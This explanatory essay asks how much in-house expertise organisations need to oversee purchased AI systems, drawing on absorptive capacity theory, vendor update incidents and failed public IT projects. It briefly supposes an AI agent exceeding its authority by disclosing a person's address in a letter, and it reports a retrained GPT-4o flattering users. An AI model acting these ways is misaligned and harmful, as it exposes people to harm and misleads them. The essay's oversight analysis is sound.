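# How much in-house expertise an organisation needs to oversee the AI it deploys

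## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and which parts fall to the deployer?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, read medical scans, answer customers and write software, and most of them buy the systems they use. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is the system's *deployer*. The company that builds or sells the system is the *vendor* (European Union law calls the builder the "provider"). The underlying model often comes from a third company, the model's developer. Many products consist of a general-purpose language model from a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to which the vendor has added its own instructions, data connections and screens. The deployer is responsible for what the system does, although it did not build it and usually cannot inspect its inner workings. To oversee the system, the deployer has to notice when something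 goes wrong and correct it. No study has measured how much in-house expertise this takes in general, so an answer has to start from the tasks involved.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system to sort incoming claims. The system uses each application and its supporting documents to score how likely the claim is to need investigation. Claims above a cut-off go to a specialist team, and the rest go to ordinary caseworkers for quick payment. The vendor built the product on a language model rented from a developer, with which the agency has no contract. If the system starts sending honest claimants with irregular earnings to the specialist team, they will wait weeks for their money and complain to the agency.

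### What can go wrong

*Misbehaviour* is anything an AI system does, with or without intent, that the deployer would reject if they saw it, from a wrong answer to an unauthorised action.

The simplest kind of failure is error on the deployer's own cases. A system can do well in the vendor's tests and badly on the agency's claims, because the agency has its own forms, rules and claimants. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and on workshops with more than 250 participants for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They observe that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

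A system can also start well and get worse. *Drift* is a change in performance over time caused by changes in the inputs, users or surroundings. For example, if Parliament amends an eligibility rule, or a large employer closes and a different sort of claimant applies, the scores may no longer fit the current rules or claimants, even though the vendor has changed nothing.

A vendor update changes the system itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The change can be in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or in the layer around the model: the standing instructions known as the system prompt, the filters on outputs, or the routing of requests between models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often such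 changes happen. The researchers sent hourly queries to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which customers' software reaches a model) from ten providers for more than four months. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to its next word or word fragment, and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of those tracked. They could not confirm most of these changes, and a shift in probabilities may alter nothing that a claimant would notice. But they set a high bar for a flag, so they will have missed small changes.

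The last kind arises with an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text or scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes sequences of actions that are each ordinary but together inconsistent with the authorised task. For example, if the agency's agent is allowed to open claimants' records and write letters, it could open the record of a claimant's estranged husband and quote his address in a letter to her. It would then have exceeded its authority using only the powers it was given.

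### The oversight loop

Oversight runs through five steps: detect a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do, correct it, and check that the correction worked.

Detecting problems requires a standard to compare the system with. The agency can draw a random sample of claims, including those that the system passed as routine, and have experienced caseworkers sort them again without seeing the score. This requires people who can recognise a correct decision and someone who knows enough statistics to choose the sample size. Many organisations do less. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they lacked cases with a known right answer to test against. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls existing monitoring "manual, sporadic, and reactive", and cites a review in which only 9%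 of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. By default, organisations learn of problems through complaints. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, notes that damage from model updates goes undetected until users complain. A benefits agency cannot rely on complaints to reveal errors, since claimants do not know how the system sorted them.

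Diagnosis means finding the cause. The agency saves a lot of work here by running a fixed set of old claims through the system every week. If the scores on those claims move by more than their normal variation, something in the system has changed. If they hold steady while live results get worse, the claims coming in have probably changed, which is known as drift. *You've Changed* (2025), which presents a method for detecting changes in a model from its text alone, makes the same point about where to look first. It also states that the method cannot establish what caused a fault in the customer's application. To find that cause, someone has to read logs and understand how the product fits together. This is harder still with agents, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that locating a fault from the record of an agent's actions remains difficult.

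Deciding what to do about a fault is a manager's job more than an engineer's. Stopping the system may create a backlog that hurts more claimants than the fault does. Whoever decides needs to understand both harms and have the authority to act, but organisations often leave unclear who has that authority. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

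Correction then depends on the diagnosis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that existing tools mostly respond by blocking forbidden outputs or retraining the model automatically. It calls for a catalogue that matches causes to remedies, such as isolating a bad data source, returning to an earlier version, switching to a fallback model or sending cases to a human. A deployer that rents its model cannot retrain it, so these less developed remedies matter most to the agency.

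The last step, checking the fix, is easy to skip. The agency compares performance before and after the change, on the fixed set of cases and on a fresh sample, to see whether the old fault remains and whether new problems have appeared. A higher cut-off, for example, will send fewer honest claimants to the investigators but let more fraudulent claims through.

### A vendor update in 2026

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a tool in which its Claude models write and edit software. In March and April 2026 customers complained that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium to cut delays. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning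 once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep messages short, which made the code worse. It reversed these changes on 7, 10 and 20 April respectively.

Customers were the first to notice Claude Code's monthlong decline. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had tracked defects, security issues and completed tasks and measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic at first attributed the complaints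 to deliberate changes it had already listed in its public changelog.

The vendor's own checks had missed the problems. Anthropic writes that the caching bug passed human and automated code review, and that the instruction to keep messages short showed no bad result in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, a broader set of tests was run, and one showed a 3% drop. The 3% and 47% figures measure different things, and neither establishes how bad the decline was. Axios also raised the possibility that some users had simply grown used to a tool that once impressed them. But the vendor itself supplied the dates and causes, and it said that users who sent in specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

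Anthropic did announce the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product, and most users kept it. A customer that does not measure results on its own work has little basis for judging such a notice. The changes did not affect customers whose software called the model directly through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), so a deployer had to know how it accessed Claude before it could tell whether it was affected.

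### What each party can change

Claude Code users could put the effort setting back to high themselves. The caching bug had no such switch, although a user who knew the cause could have opened a fresh session instead of resuming an old one. The instruction about message length was Anthropic's to withdraw. Most deployers face a similar mixture. For the benefits agency the levers are these:

| Lever | What the agency could do | Where it falls short |
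|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Return incomplete forms before scoring; keep one type of document out of the system | No help if the model misreads ordinary claims |
| Instructions | Reword the guidance on irregular earnings | Works only if the product exposes its instructions; a new wording can upset other cases |
| Thresholds | Move the score at which a claim goes to investigators | Trades delayed claims against missed fraud; the ranking stays as bad as it was |
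| Permissions | Remove an agent's power to alter records | Staff take back the work |
| Version | Stay on a tested version and try out the next one before moving | Providers retire old versions |
| Whether the system runs | Switch it off and sort by hand | Needs staff who still know how |

The agency cannot change a model's training or weights, and often its vendor cannot either, because the developer controls them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its formal tests looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI then made two changes to ChatGPT that no customer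 could have made. It softened the effect with a new system prompt within days, and then restored the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

Of the deployer's controls, choosing the model version needs the most technical care. Providers may offer a dated name, which should always refer to the same version, and an alias, which moves to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" had moved through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only five of the nine providers they examined document a name that lets a customer stay on one version. Even a dated name may not always refer to the same version. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, developers protested that requests for a preview model dated 25 March were going to a version dated 6 May. One of them had found the newer name in the version field of the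 system's reply. Others correctly answered that Google's terms, which a careful buyer would have read beforehand, allowed preview models to change without notice.

Where pinning does keep the model version fixed, the deployer can test a new version before switching to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", automatic checks that block a new version until it meets the deployer's own standards. The benefits agency, however, does not rent the model directly from the developer. Its vendor controls which version is pinned, and the agency can control the date of a change only if its contract gives it that right.

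### Three kinds of expertise

That last point concerns the contract, which is easy to leave out when discussing "AI expertise". *Technical* expertise covers tests, statistics, logs and how the parts of a product fit together. *Subject-matter* expertise is knowledge of the work itself, here benefit claims. *Contractual* expertise is knowing what the agency can demand of its vendor, including access to logs, notice of changes, the right to run tests and the terms for leaving the contract.

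A provider's contract may restrict how a deployer tests its system. Abraham and Bucknall report that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could do so. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid certain competing uses in language that might cover benchmarking. A dispute seems unlikely, since an agency that checks its own claims is hardly a competitor, but somebody should still settle in writing whether testing is allowed before the analysts begin.

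Deployers need subject-matter expertise just as much, even when an agent leaves a full technical record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises deployers to have subject-matter experts regularly read samples of an agent's action records, because many failures don't show in the final output.

In practice the three have to work on the same problem together. An analyst at the agency sees that referrals of seasonal workers have doubled since May. A caseworker reads thirty of the files and recognises the gaps in earnings as normal for fruit pickers. The contract manager, who had insisted on a log of changes, finds that the vendor switched to a new model on 3 May. If any one of them were missing, the agency would have a suspicion it could not act on. One participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues warned that an organisation with too few AI experts risks "blind spots and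 overconfidence". How much of this work an agency must be able to do alone depends on how it uses the AI, and can range from buying wisely to replacing the system.

### Overseeing decisions and overseeing a system

Laws and policies often ask for "human oversight", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the three forms usually distinguished. A human *in the loop* approves every decision, a human *on the loop* watches and steps in when something unusual happens, and a human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Many organisations take "human oversight" to mean the first. Someone over the loop can cover far more decisions than someone in the loop, but learns late of harm to any one person.

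Approving decisions one at a time has the opposite weakness, because each reviewer sees too few cases to notice a change in the error rate. Suppose an update doubles the share of claims that the system sends to the wrong queue, from 2% to 4%. A caseworker who handles 50 claims a week would go from seeing one misrouted claim in an average week to seeing two, a difference that chance alone often produces. Across an agency with 5,000 claims a week, the number would rise from about 100 to about 200, when chance would normally move it by ten or so. A random sample of 500 claims is enough to detect the change, since the expected number of misrouted claims rises from 10 to 20, against a normal variation of about three, which is enough to start an inquiry.

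Someone in the agency therefore has to be responsible for the count, which is a matter of how the agency organises itself. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that an institution can fail to oversee even a well-designed and fully interpretable system if its own structure does not suit the task. One such mismatch is periodic review of a system that sorts claims all day. Another is relying on the agency's investigators, who see only the claims that the system sends them. However carefully they work, they never see a fraudulent claim that the system passed as routine.

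## Why does an organisation need knowledge of its own to use outside expertise?

The benefits agency would need some knowledge of the subject even if it hired a consultancy to test the system, had the vendor's engineers explain the logs and asked a law firm to read the contract. Someone at the agency would still have to choose the consultancy, tell it what to test, judge its report and persuade caseworkers to act on it. One explanation for this need, from the economics of innovation, centres on *absorptive capacity*, an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it.

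Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term for individual firms in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). They argued that research and development (R&D) produces new information and also teaches a firm to understand research done elsewhere. A firm that does no R&D may therefore get little from other people's discoveries, even published ones. Economists had usually assumed that R&D produces only new information, and that rivals can pick up whatever leaks out at no cost.

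### What people and groups already know

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that people store new facts by linking them to what they already know. Two people can therefore learn very different amounts from the same briefing. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. At the agency, an analyst who has tested one scoring system will learn more from a vendor's test report than a colleague who has never seen such a system. A short course is unlikely to close that gap. Research cited by Cohen and Levinthal suggests that when practice on one kind of problem stops too early, little carries over to the next.

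An organisation's absorptive capacity depends on more than its employees' individual capacities, because knowledge has to get from the person who encounters it to someone who can use it. Often a *gatekeeper*, who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, passes it on. The agency's gatekeeper might be an analyst who reads the vendor's release notes and warns the claims managers that the new version handles scanned payslips differently. The warning is useless if the managers don't know which claimants send scanned payslips, or why a new version might treat them worse. Cohen and Levinthal therefore hold that a few gatekeepers may not be enough, and that the group around them also needs background knowledge, especially when its members are highly specialised.

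They also think that a single gatekeeper works badly when a technology changes fast and unpredictably, because nobody can say in advance which part of the organisation will need a piece of news. They advise exposing a fairly broad range of people to outside developments. AI changes this way. A change in how a model reads documents might matter to the agency's payments team, its appeals team or nobody at all, and one busy analyst will not always guess correctly.

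Cohen and Levinthal favour partial overlap in what these people know. People who share too little cannot follow one another, while those who share too much talk easily among themselves but learn little from anyone else, and in the extreme reject outside ideas because they did not think of them first. Cohen and Levinthal add that people need to know who else knows what. They give the example of Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years. The agency could do something similar by seconding a caseworker to its analysts. In the earlier example, the analyst who noticed the jump in referrals of seasonal workers knew enough about claims to suspect that a caseworker could explain it.

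Hiring or contracting for the missing knowledge helps only in part, because much of what a firm needs to know is specific to that firm and staff learn it by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated, particularly those who develop products and processes. A data scientist who joins the agency knows how to draw a sample but still has to learn that fruit pickers have gaps in their earnings.

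*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) gives a slightly more favourable view of outside help. Firms in cities with plentiful expert services can use them in place of some internal resources, though the gain depends on the task and on the firm's own capabilities. According to the same paper, however, a firm that has given up its own exploratory work may be less able to assess the technology it buys. If so, a consultancy is most useful to an agency that already has a competent analyst, and the agencies that most need help benefit less from it.

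### The model

*Innovation and Learning* also put the argument into mathematics. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the central equation:

z = M + γ(θ ΣMⱼ + T)

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the new knowledge that a firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's investment in its own research.
- Mⱼ is the research investment of another firm, j, and Σ adds up the investments of all the other firms in the industry.
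- θ (theta) is the fraction of that research that leaks out, between 0 and 1. Patents and secrecy lower it.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the firm can take in and use, also between 0 and 1. This is its absorptive capacity.

The firm's own research adds to its knowledge directly, as M, and also raises γ, the share of outside knowledge it can absorb, though each further unit of research raises γ by less than the one before. γ is lower when outside knowledge is harder to learn. Cohen and Levinthal say this happens when the knowledge is complex, builds on a long chain of earlier findings, changes quickly, has not been written down clearly, or was produced without the firm's needs in mind.

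The original model specifies which way γ moves but not its exact shape. Dreyfus picks a convenient one, γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where e is about 2.718 and d stands for difficulty. The numbers in the following example are all illustrative. Suppose a firm's rivals together do 100 units of research, of which 40% leaks out, and universities produce another 60 units of relevant knowledge. The outside pool is then 0.4 × 100 + 60 = 100 units. The table shows the result for an easier field (d = 20) and one twice as hard (d = 40).

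| Own research (M) | Easier field: share absorbed (γ) | Easier field: knowledge gained (z) | Harder field: share absorbed (γ) | Harder field: knowledge gained (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 39% | 49 | 22% | 32 |
| 20 | 63% | 83 | 39% | 59 |
| 40 | 86% | 126 | 63% | 103 |

A firm that does no research gets nothing from a pool of 100 units of outside knowledge. In the easier field, a firm that increases its research from 10 units to 20 gains 34 units of knowledge, 10 from the research itself and 24 from absorbing more of the pool. In the harder field, a firm needs 40 units of research to absorb the same share of the pool that it could absorb with 20 in the easier one.

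Cohen and Levinthal also assume that an extra unit of a firm's own research adds more to absorption in harder fields. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that this cannot hold for the very hardest fields, because slightly more research will not help much when outside knowledge is almost impossible to absorb. The table supports their objection. Going from 10 units to 20 raises the share absorbed by 24 percentage points in the easier field but by only 17 in the harder one. The gains are equal only when the firm goes from 20 units to 40. If that pattern applied to AI, a first specialist in a very difficult area might achieve little alone, although the size of the effect depends on the curve that Dreyfus happened to choose. Leahy and Neary also find it unsatisfactory that in the original model the share a firm absorbs doesn't depend on how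 much outside knowledge there is.

Cohen and Levinthal also tested their model against data. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they would spend more on it where relevant outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They combined a survey of R&D lab managers with US government figures on R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 by 1,719 business units in 318 manufacturing firms. They could not observe how hard knowledge was to absorb, so they treated basic sciences such as physics as harder than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic research is less tailored to a firm's needs.

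R&D spending followed the prediction. It was higher by about 0.19% of sales where managers rated a basic science one point more relevant on a seven-point scale, and lower by 0.08% where they rated an applied science one point more relevant. The exception was computer science, an applied field whose estimate looked like those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that its rapid pace made it harder to follow. These results fit the idea that firms spend on R&D in order to learn, but nobody measured how much they learned.

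### Losing the ability to notice

The equation covers a single period. Over several periods, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may drop out of it for good, even if it acted sensibly at each step. Cohen and Levinthal call this *lockout*, and it has two causes. First, the firm no longer understands the signs that the field has become important, so it doesn't revise its opinion of the field. In their words, "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately". Second, if the firm does change its mind, it has less knowledge to build on, so catching up costs more than keeping up would have.

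They connect this with how organisations decide when to look for something better. A firm with deep technical knowledge looks for opportunities even when business is good, while a firm with little waits until an ordinary measure such as profit or market share disappoints. An agency that relies on complaints to learn about its AI system is like the second firm. If it lets its analysts go and complaints stay low, that will look like proof that it never needed the analysts, even if the system is holding back honest claimants.

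There is less evidence for lockout than for the model. Cohen and Levinthal offer examples, such as the makers of electromechanical calculators that left the industry when electronics arrived, but their spending data don't show how firms change over time. Aghion and Jaravel make a related argument about countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. When the rest of the world learns more, a country with very little absorptive capacity may gain no extra incentive to build it, because it could use so little of the new knowledge. They conclude that public policy may have to encourage this investment when private incentives do not.

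A deployer can also lose knowledge by automating the work that produced it. Cohen and Levinthal note that manufacturing firms gain absorptive capacity through production as well as research, since people who run a process every day can tell whether a new idea would improve it. Caseworkers who sort claims by hand likewise keep up their sense of what a normal claim looks like. Once the system does the sorting, they no longer gain that knowledge from their daily work, and the agency has to set aside time for staff to sort sample claims themselves.

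### Three refinements

An organisation can absorb outside knowledge without acting on it. Zahra and George, in *Absorptive capacity* (2002), separate *potential* capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, from *realised* capacity, the ability to transform it and put it to use. An agency whose analysts understand every release note, but whose managers never change a threshold as a result, has plenty of potential capacity and little realised capacity. In terms of the oversight loop, it can detect and diagnose problems but does not correct them, so hiring another analyst would not help it much.

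How much an organisation can learn also depends on who is teaching it. *Absorptive Capacity*, a review of the field by Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), describes Lane and Lubatkin's idea of *relative* absorptive capacity, which treats two firms as a student and a teacher. The student learns best when the two share basic knowledge but have different specialisms, and when they have similar structures, pay policies and commercial outlooks. The agency might therefore learn easily from a long-established supplier of benefits software but struggle, with the same staff, to learn from an AI start-up. If it changes vendor, some of its knowledge about dealing with the old one loses its value.

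The refinement closest to the deployer's position comes from a study of aircraft engine makers. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt studied firms that relied on outside suppliers for control systems but kept engineers who understood those systems. They argued that such firms need to know about more than they make, for two reasons. The technologies in an engine advance at different speeds, which creates imbalances between the parts. The parts also affect one another in ways that nobody can fully predict, and the firm that assembles the engine has to deal with the results.

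Both reasons apply to the agency. The developer's model, the vendor's product and the eligibility rules change on separate timetables, and some problems in how they interact will appear only in the agency's own claims. The comparison is limited, though, because an engine maker is an engineering firm that assembles the product itself, while the agency buys a product its vendor has already assembled. The study gives a buyer good reason to understand things it doesn't build, but it doesn't show how deeply a benefits agency needs to understand them.

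### How good is the evidence?

Later research has mostly supported the basic idea. Leahy and Neary list several studies that fit it, including one of industries in thirteen rich countries. They find a study of exporters most persuasive. It used one dataset to identify the innovators and another to measure spillovers, meaning knowledge that leaks from other firms. The innovators' exports responded more to spillovers than other firms' exports did.

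Many researchers have measured absorptive capacity by R&D spending, usually as a share of sales, which is easy to find in company accounts but misses whatever firms learn in other ways. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) compared established firms that did R&D with those that did none, in an economy that was catching up with richer ones. The firms without R&D gained from knowledge produced both inside and outside their own industry, while those with R&D gained only from knowledge produced inside it. If R&D spending measured absorptive capacity well, the result should have been closer to the reverse.

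The study's explanation is that firms without R&D build absorptive capacity by other means. That may be right, but the study infers the capacity from the benefit, and the same figures would fit if those firms needed no special capacity. Lim (2000) gives some support to the study's explanation in *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, arguing that a firm's own research helps it absorb the knowledge of a scientific discipline, while other mechanisms suit knowledge tied to a particular application. A benefits agency does no R&D, so the usual measure would put its capacity at zero even if it had twenty years' experience of checking software.

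Researchers have also used the concept of absorptive capacity loosely. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that different studies examined different causes of it, partly because of what data were available. One counted the research communities a firm took part in. Another, on makers of computer modems, used R&D intensity and found that performance in developing new products rose with it up to a point and then fell. Lane, Koka and Pathak, in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analysed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had come to treat an abstract idea as a thing, which had stifled work on it.

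*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 works cite the concept of absorptive capacity, but concludes that, with very few exceptions, the routines that make up the capacity "remain a black box". An agency would most like to know about these routines, because knowing them would show it what its staff should do each week.

### From innovation to oversight

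Cohen and Levinthal wanted to explain innovation, which is a different task from oversight. Part of their theory even suggests that a buyer of AI needs little knowledge of its own. Knowledge from suppliers is closer to a firm's needs than knowledge from universities, so it should take less research to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal also expect an innovation to spread faster when its makers have built it fully into a piece of equipment, such as a "user friendly" computer. A finished AI product with a simple interface fits that description, so on their reasoning the agency could use it without knowing much about AI.

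An organisation can use a polished AI product without expertise, but the features that make the product easy to use also hide what an overseer has to look at, such as the version of the model, the standing instructions and the cases on which the score is unreliable. Organisations used to have to learn something about a technology to operate it. With a polished product they can skip that stage, so they lack that knowledge when the first serious fault occurs.

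The equation also has no term for outside knowledge that is useless or misleading, so every unit absorbed adds to z. But a vendor wants to keep its contract, which gives it reason to present its system favourably. Suppose it reports that the system sorts 95% of claims correctly. If 95% of claims are routine, a system that passed every claim as routine would be right just as often and find no fraud. An agency that was only good at absorbing information would repeat the figure to its board. To do better, someone has to ask what share of the suspicious claims the system caught, then check the answer on the agency's own cases.

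Cohen and Levinthal note in a footnote that markets for information often fail because the less informed side cannot value what it is buying and the better informed side tries to profit from that. Their theory applies to oversight only if it includes this point. Prior knowledge mainly helps an innovating firm recognise good ideas, but an overseer uses it to recognise bad claims and must sometimes reject claims it fully understands.

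A vendor can also say nothing. The model treats the fraction θ that leaks out as a fact about the industry, which the firm takes as given, but the agency's vendor decides what to reveal, within the limits of the contract. If it reveals nothing about a change, the agency's analysts have nothing to absorb, however high γ is. Expertise still helps indirectly, because a contract manager who understands version changes knows to ask for notice of them before signing. The agency can also produce knowledge that no vendor could supply by having its caseworkers re-sort a sample of claims, which counts as its own research under M.

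The agency's incentives also differ from those of the firms in the model, which invest in learning because knowledge raises their profits. When the agency's system sends honest claims to the wrong queue, most of the harm falls on the claimants, and the agency may notice only a rise in correspondence. If firms with their own money at stake can underinvest in absorptive capacity, as Cohen and Levinthal believe, a public agency seems likely to do so too, unless someone outside it insists on the investment.

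The model can't be used to calculate how many staff an organisation needs, because its quantities are units of research and fractions of knowledge, and nobody has measured either for an organisation that oversees AI. With the curve that Dreyfus uses, 10 units of an organisation's own research absorb 86% of the available knowledge if difficulty is 5, but about 10% if difficulty is 100, so almost any size of team can be justified by choosing a suitable value for difficulty. An agreed measure of difficulty would not be enough to fix the number, because the same four people achieve more if two of them know the casework and all of them talk to the managers. Cohen and Levinthal did not think firms could be relied on to find the right level by themselves. The theory does predict that an agency will need more knowledge of its own if the AI model changes often, if the vendor documents it poorly, or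 if the product was designed for some other kind of work.

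## What happened when public bodies could not check their IT suppliers?

The records of failed public IT projects give a rough test of whether a buyer needs its own knowledge. When a government system fails badly enough, auditors and judges read the internal emails and question the staff, so the public eventually learns who knew about a fault and what they did about it. Private companies seldom face that kind of scrutiny. The four systems described here were conventional software, so their makers could in principle trace a fault to a line of code, which nobody can do with a large language model. But their buyers were in much the same position as most deployers of AI today, answering to the public for systems that other companies had built and understood better.

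### Horizon

In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches. The supplier was ICL Pathway, later part of Fujitsu. Computer Weekly describes Horizon as the country's largest non-military IT project at the time, and reports that warning signs went unheeded during the negotiations. Postmasters ran most branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable when the accounts showed a shortfall.

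Some of the shortfalls that Horizon showed were not real. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry under the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that the system could show false losses. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as it reached their branches. In terms of the oversight loop, people detected the problem at the very start, but the Post Office misdiagnosed it for about twenty years. It treated the missing money as real, blamed the postmasters and told the courts, expressly or by implication, that Horizon's data were wholly reliable.

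The Post Office relied mainly on Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, for technical evidence that the system was reliable. The Post Office could have run a useful check without seeing any code. The roll-out took more than two years, so an analyst could have compared unexplained shortfalls in branches that had Horizon with those in branches still waiting for it. This comparison might have missed a rare fault, but it would have provided some test of the claim that Horizon was perfectly accurate.

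The inquiry has only partly settled how much the Post Office's own employees knew. Williams is satisfied that a number of them, some senior, knew or at the very least should have known that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, could produce false data. On the second version, he states that a number of employees at both companies knew. Better expertise might have helped those who merely should have known, since they may have lacked training or curiosity, but those who knew did not need an engineer to tell them. The volume published in July 2025 concentrates on the human impact and compensation, and leaves the evidence about who knew what to later volumes. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a post on a journalist's blog, gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest.

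Williams estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Prosecutors charged about 50 to 60 more without securing a conviction. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Thirteen families believe that Horizon drove a relative to suicide. Williams could not make a definitive finding, but he regards this as a real possibility. Railton, the Post Office's chair, says in the statement *We apologise unreservedly* that 9,100 people have received over £1.2 billion in compensation.

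The correction came from outside the Post Office, when about 555 claimants took it to court and a judge accepted their main contentions in 2019. By then Fujitsu had supplied a third version of the system, which branches still use. Williams began his inquiry assuming that this version was far more robust than its predecessors, but he now writes that the assumption "may no longer be wholly justified". So a quarter of a century after the first complaints, the work of checking that the fix worked remained unfinished.

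### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It hired IBM in 2011 to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, and called the result Phoenix. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reconstructs what followed, partly from the emails of ten senior executives at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge.

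The expected savings of about C$70 million a year depended on employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. Departments were to lose about 1,200 of them, and a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, would employ 460. Many experienced advisers did not move there. Before the change, each adviser had handled an average of 184 employees' files. The department expected each to handle 200 at Miramichi, and then 400 once Phoenix arrived. By July 2015 it knew that the real figure was about 150, so the centre could manage only 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already held. The executives running the project did not change the plan, although another 92,000 files were still to come.

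In spring 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and implement, against an approved budget of $155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives also removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and planned to add them after every department had switched over. The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had listed for the launch and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. In June 2015 the executives cancelled a trial run in a single department because the software had major defects, even though the purpose of a trial is to find out how such defects affect real work.

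In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns about Phoenix, including incomplete and unsuccessful testing. The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central department, had hired the consultancy Gartner, which warned on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old system alongside the new one to compare results. A second outside review concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though its own findings showed otherwise. The executives had approved that review's questions and interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

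Oversight failed at the decision to launch Phoenix. On 18 February the executives told the Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready, and did not mention Gartner's warning. Phoenix went live six days later. The Deputy Minister had no other source of information, because the executives or their subordinates chaired most of the project's committees, and the department's internal auditors, who could have reported to him directly, never carried out the four audits of Phoenix they had planned.

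By the end of June 2017, the government had more than $520 million in outstanding overpayments and underpayments, and over 494,500 pay requests waiting. About 51% of employees had an error in their pay in one pay period in April 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. Errors were slow to correct partly because the people who used to fix them by hand were no longer there. The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before launching Phoenix, and in all but one of the plan's scenarios the system would keep running while staff worked on the problem.

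### HealthCare.gov

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had to open a national website for buying health insurance on 1 October 2013. CGI Federal built the core of the marketplace, QSSI built the hub that checked applicants' details against government records, and dozens of other contracts covered the rest. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services later found that CMS thought CGI Federal was responsible for making the parts work together, but CGI Federal did not think it had that role.

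A buyer with strong engineers might have noticed the gap in 2011, when CMS signed the main contracts. By spring 2013, even a buyer without engineers could have noticed it. In a review for the government, the consultancy McKinsey warned senior officials that the plan left too little time for testing and that no single person had authority over the project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its 2014 report on the site that CMS had moved a key readiness review from March 2013 to September, a few weeks before the launch. Contractors told Congress that end-to-end testing began only in the last two weeks before the launch.

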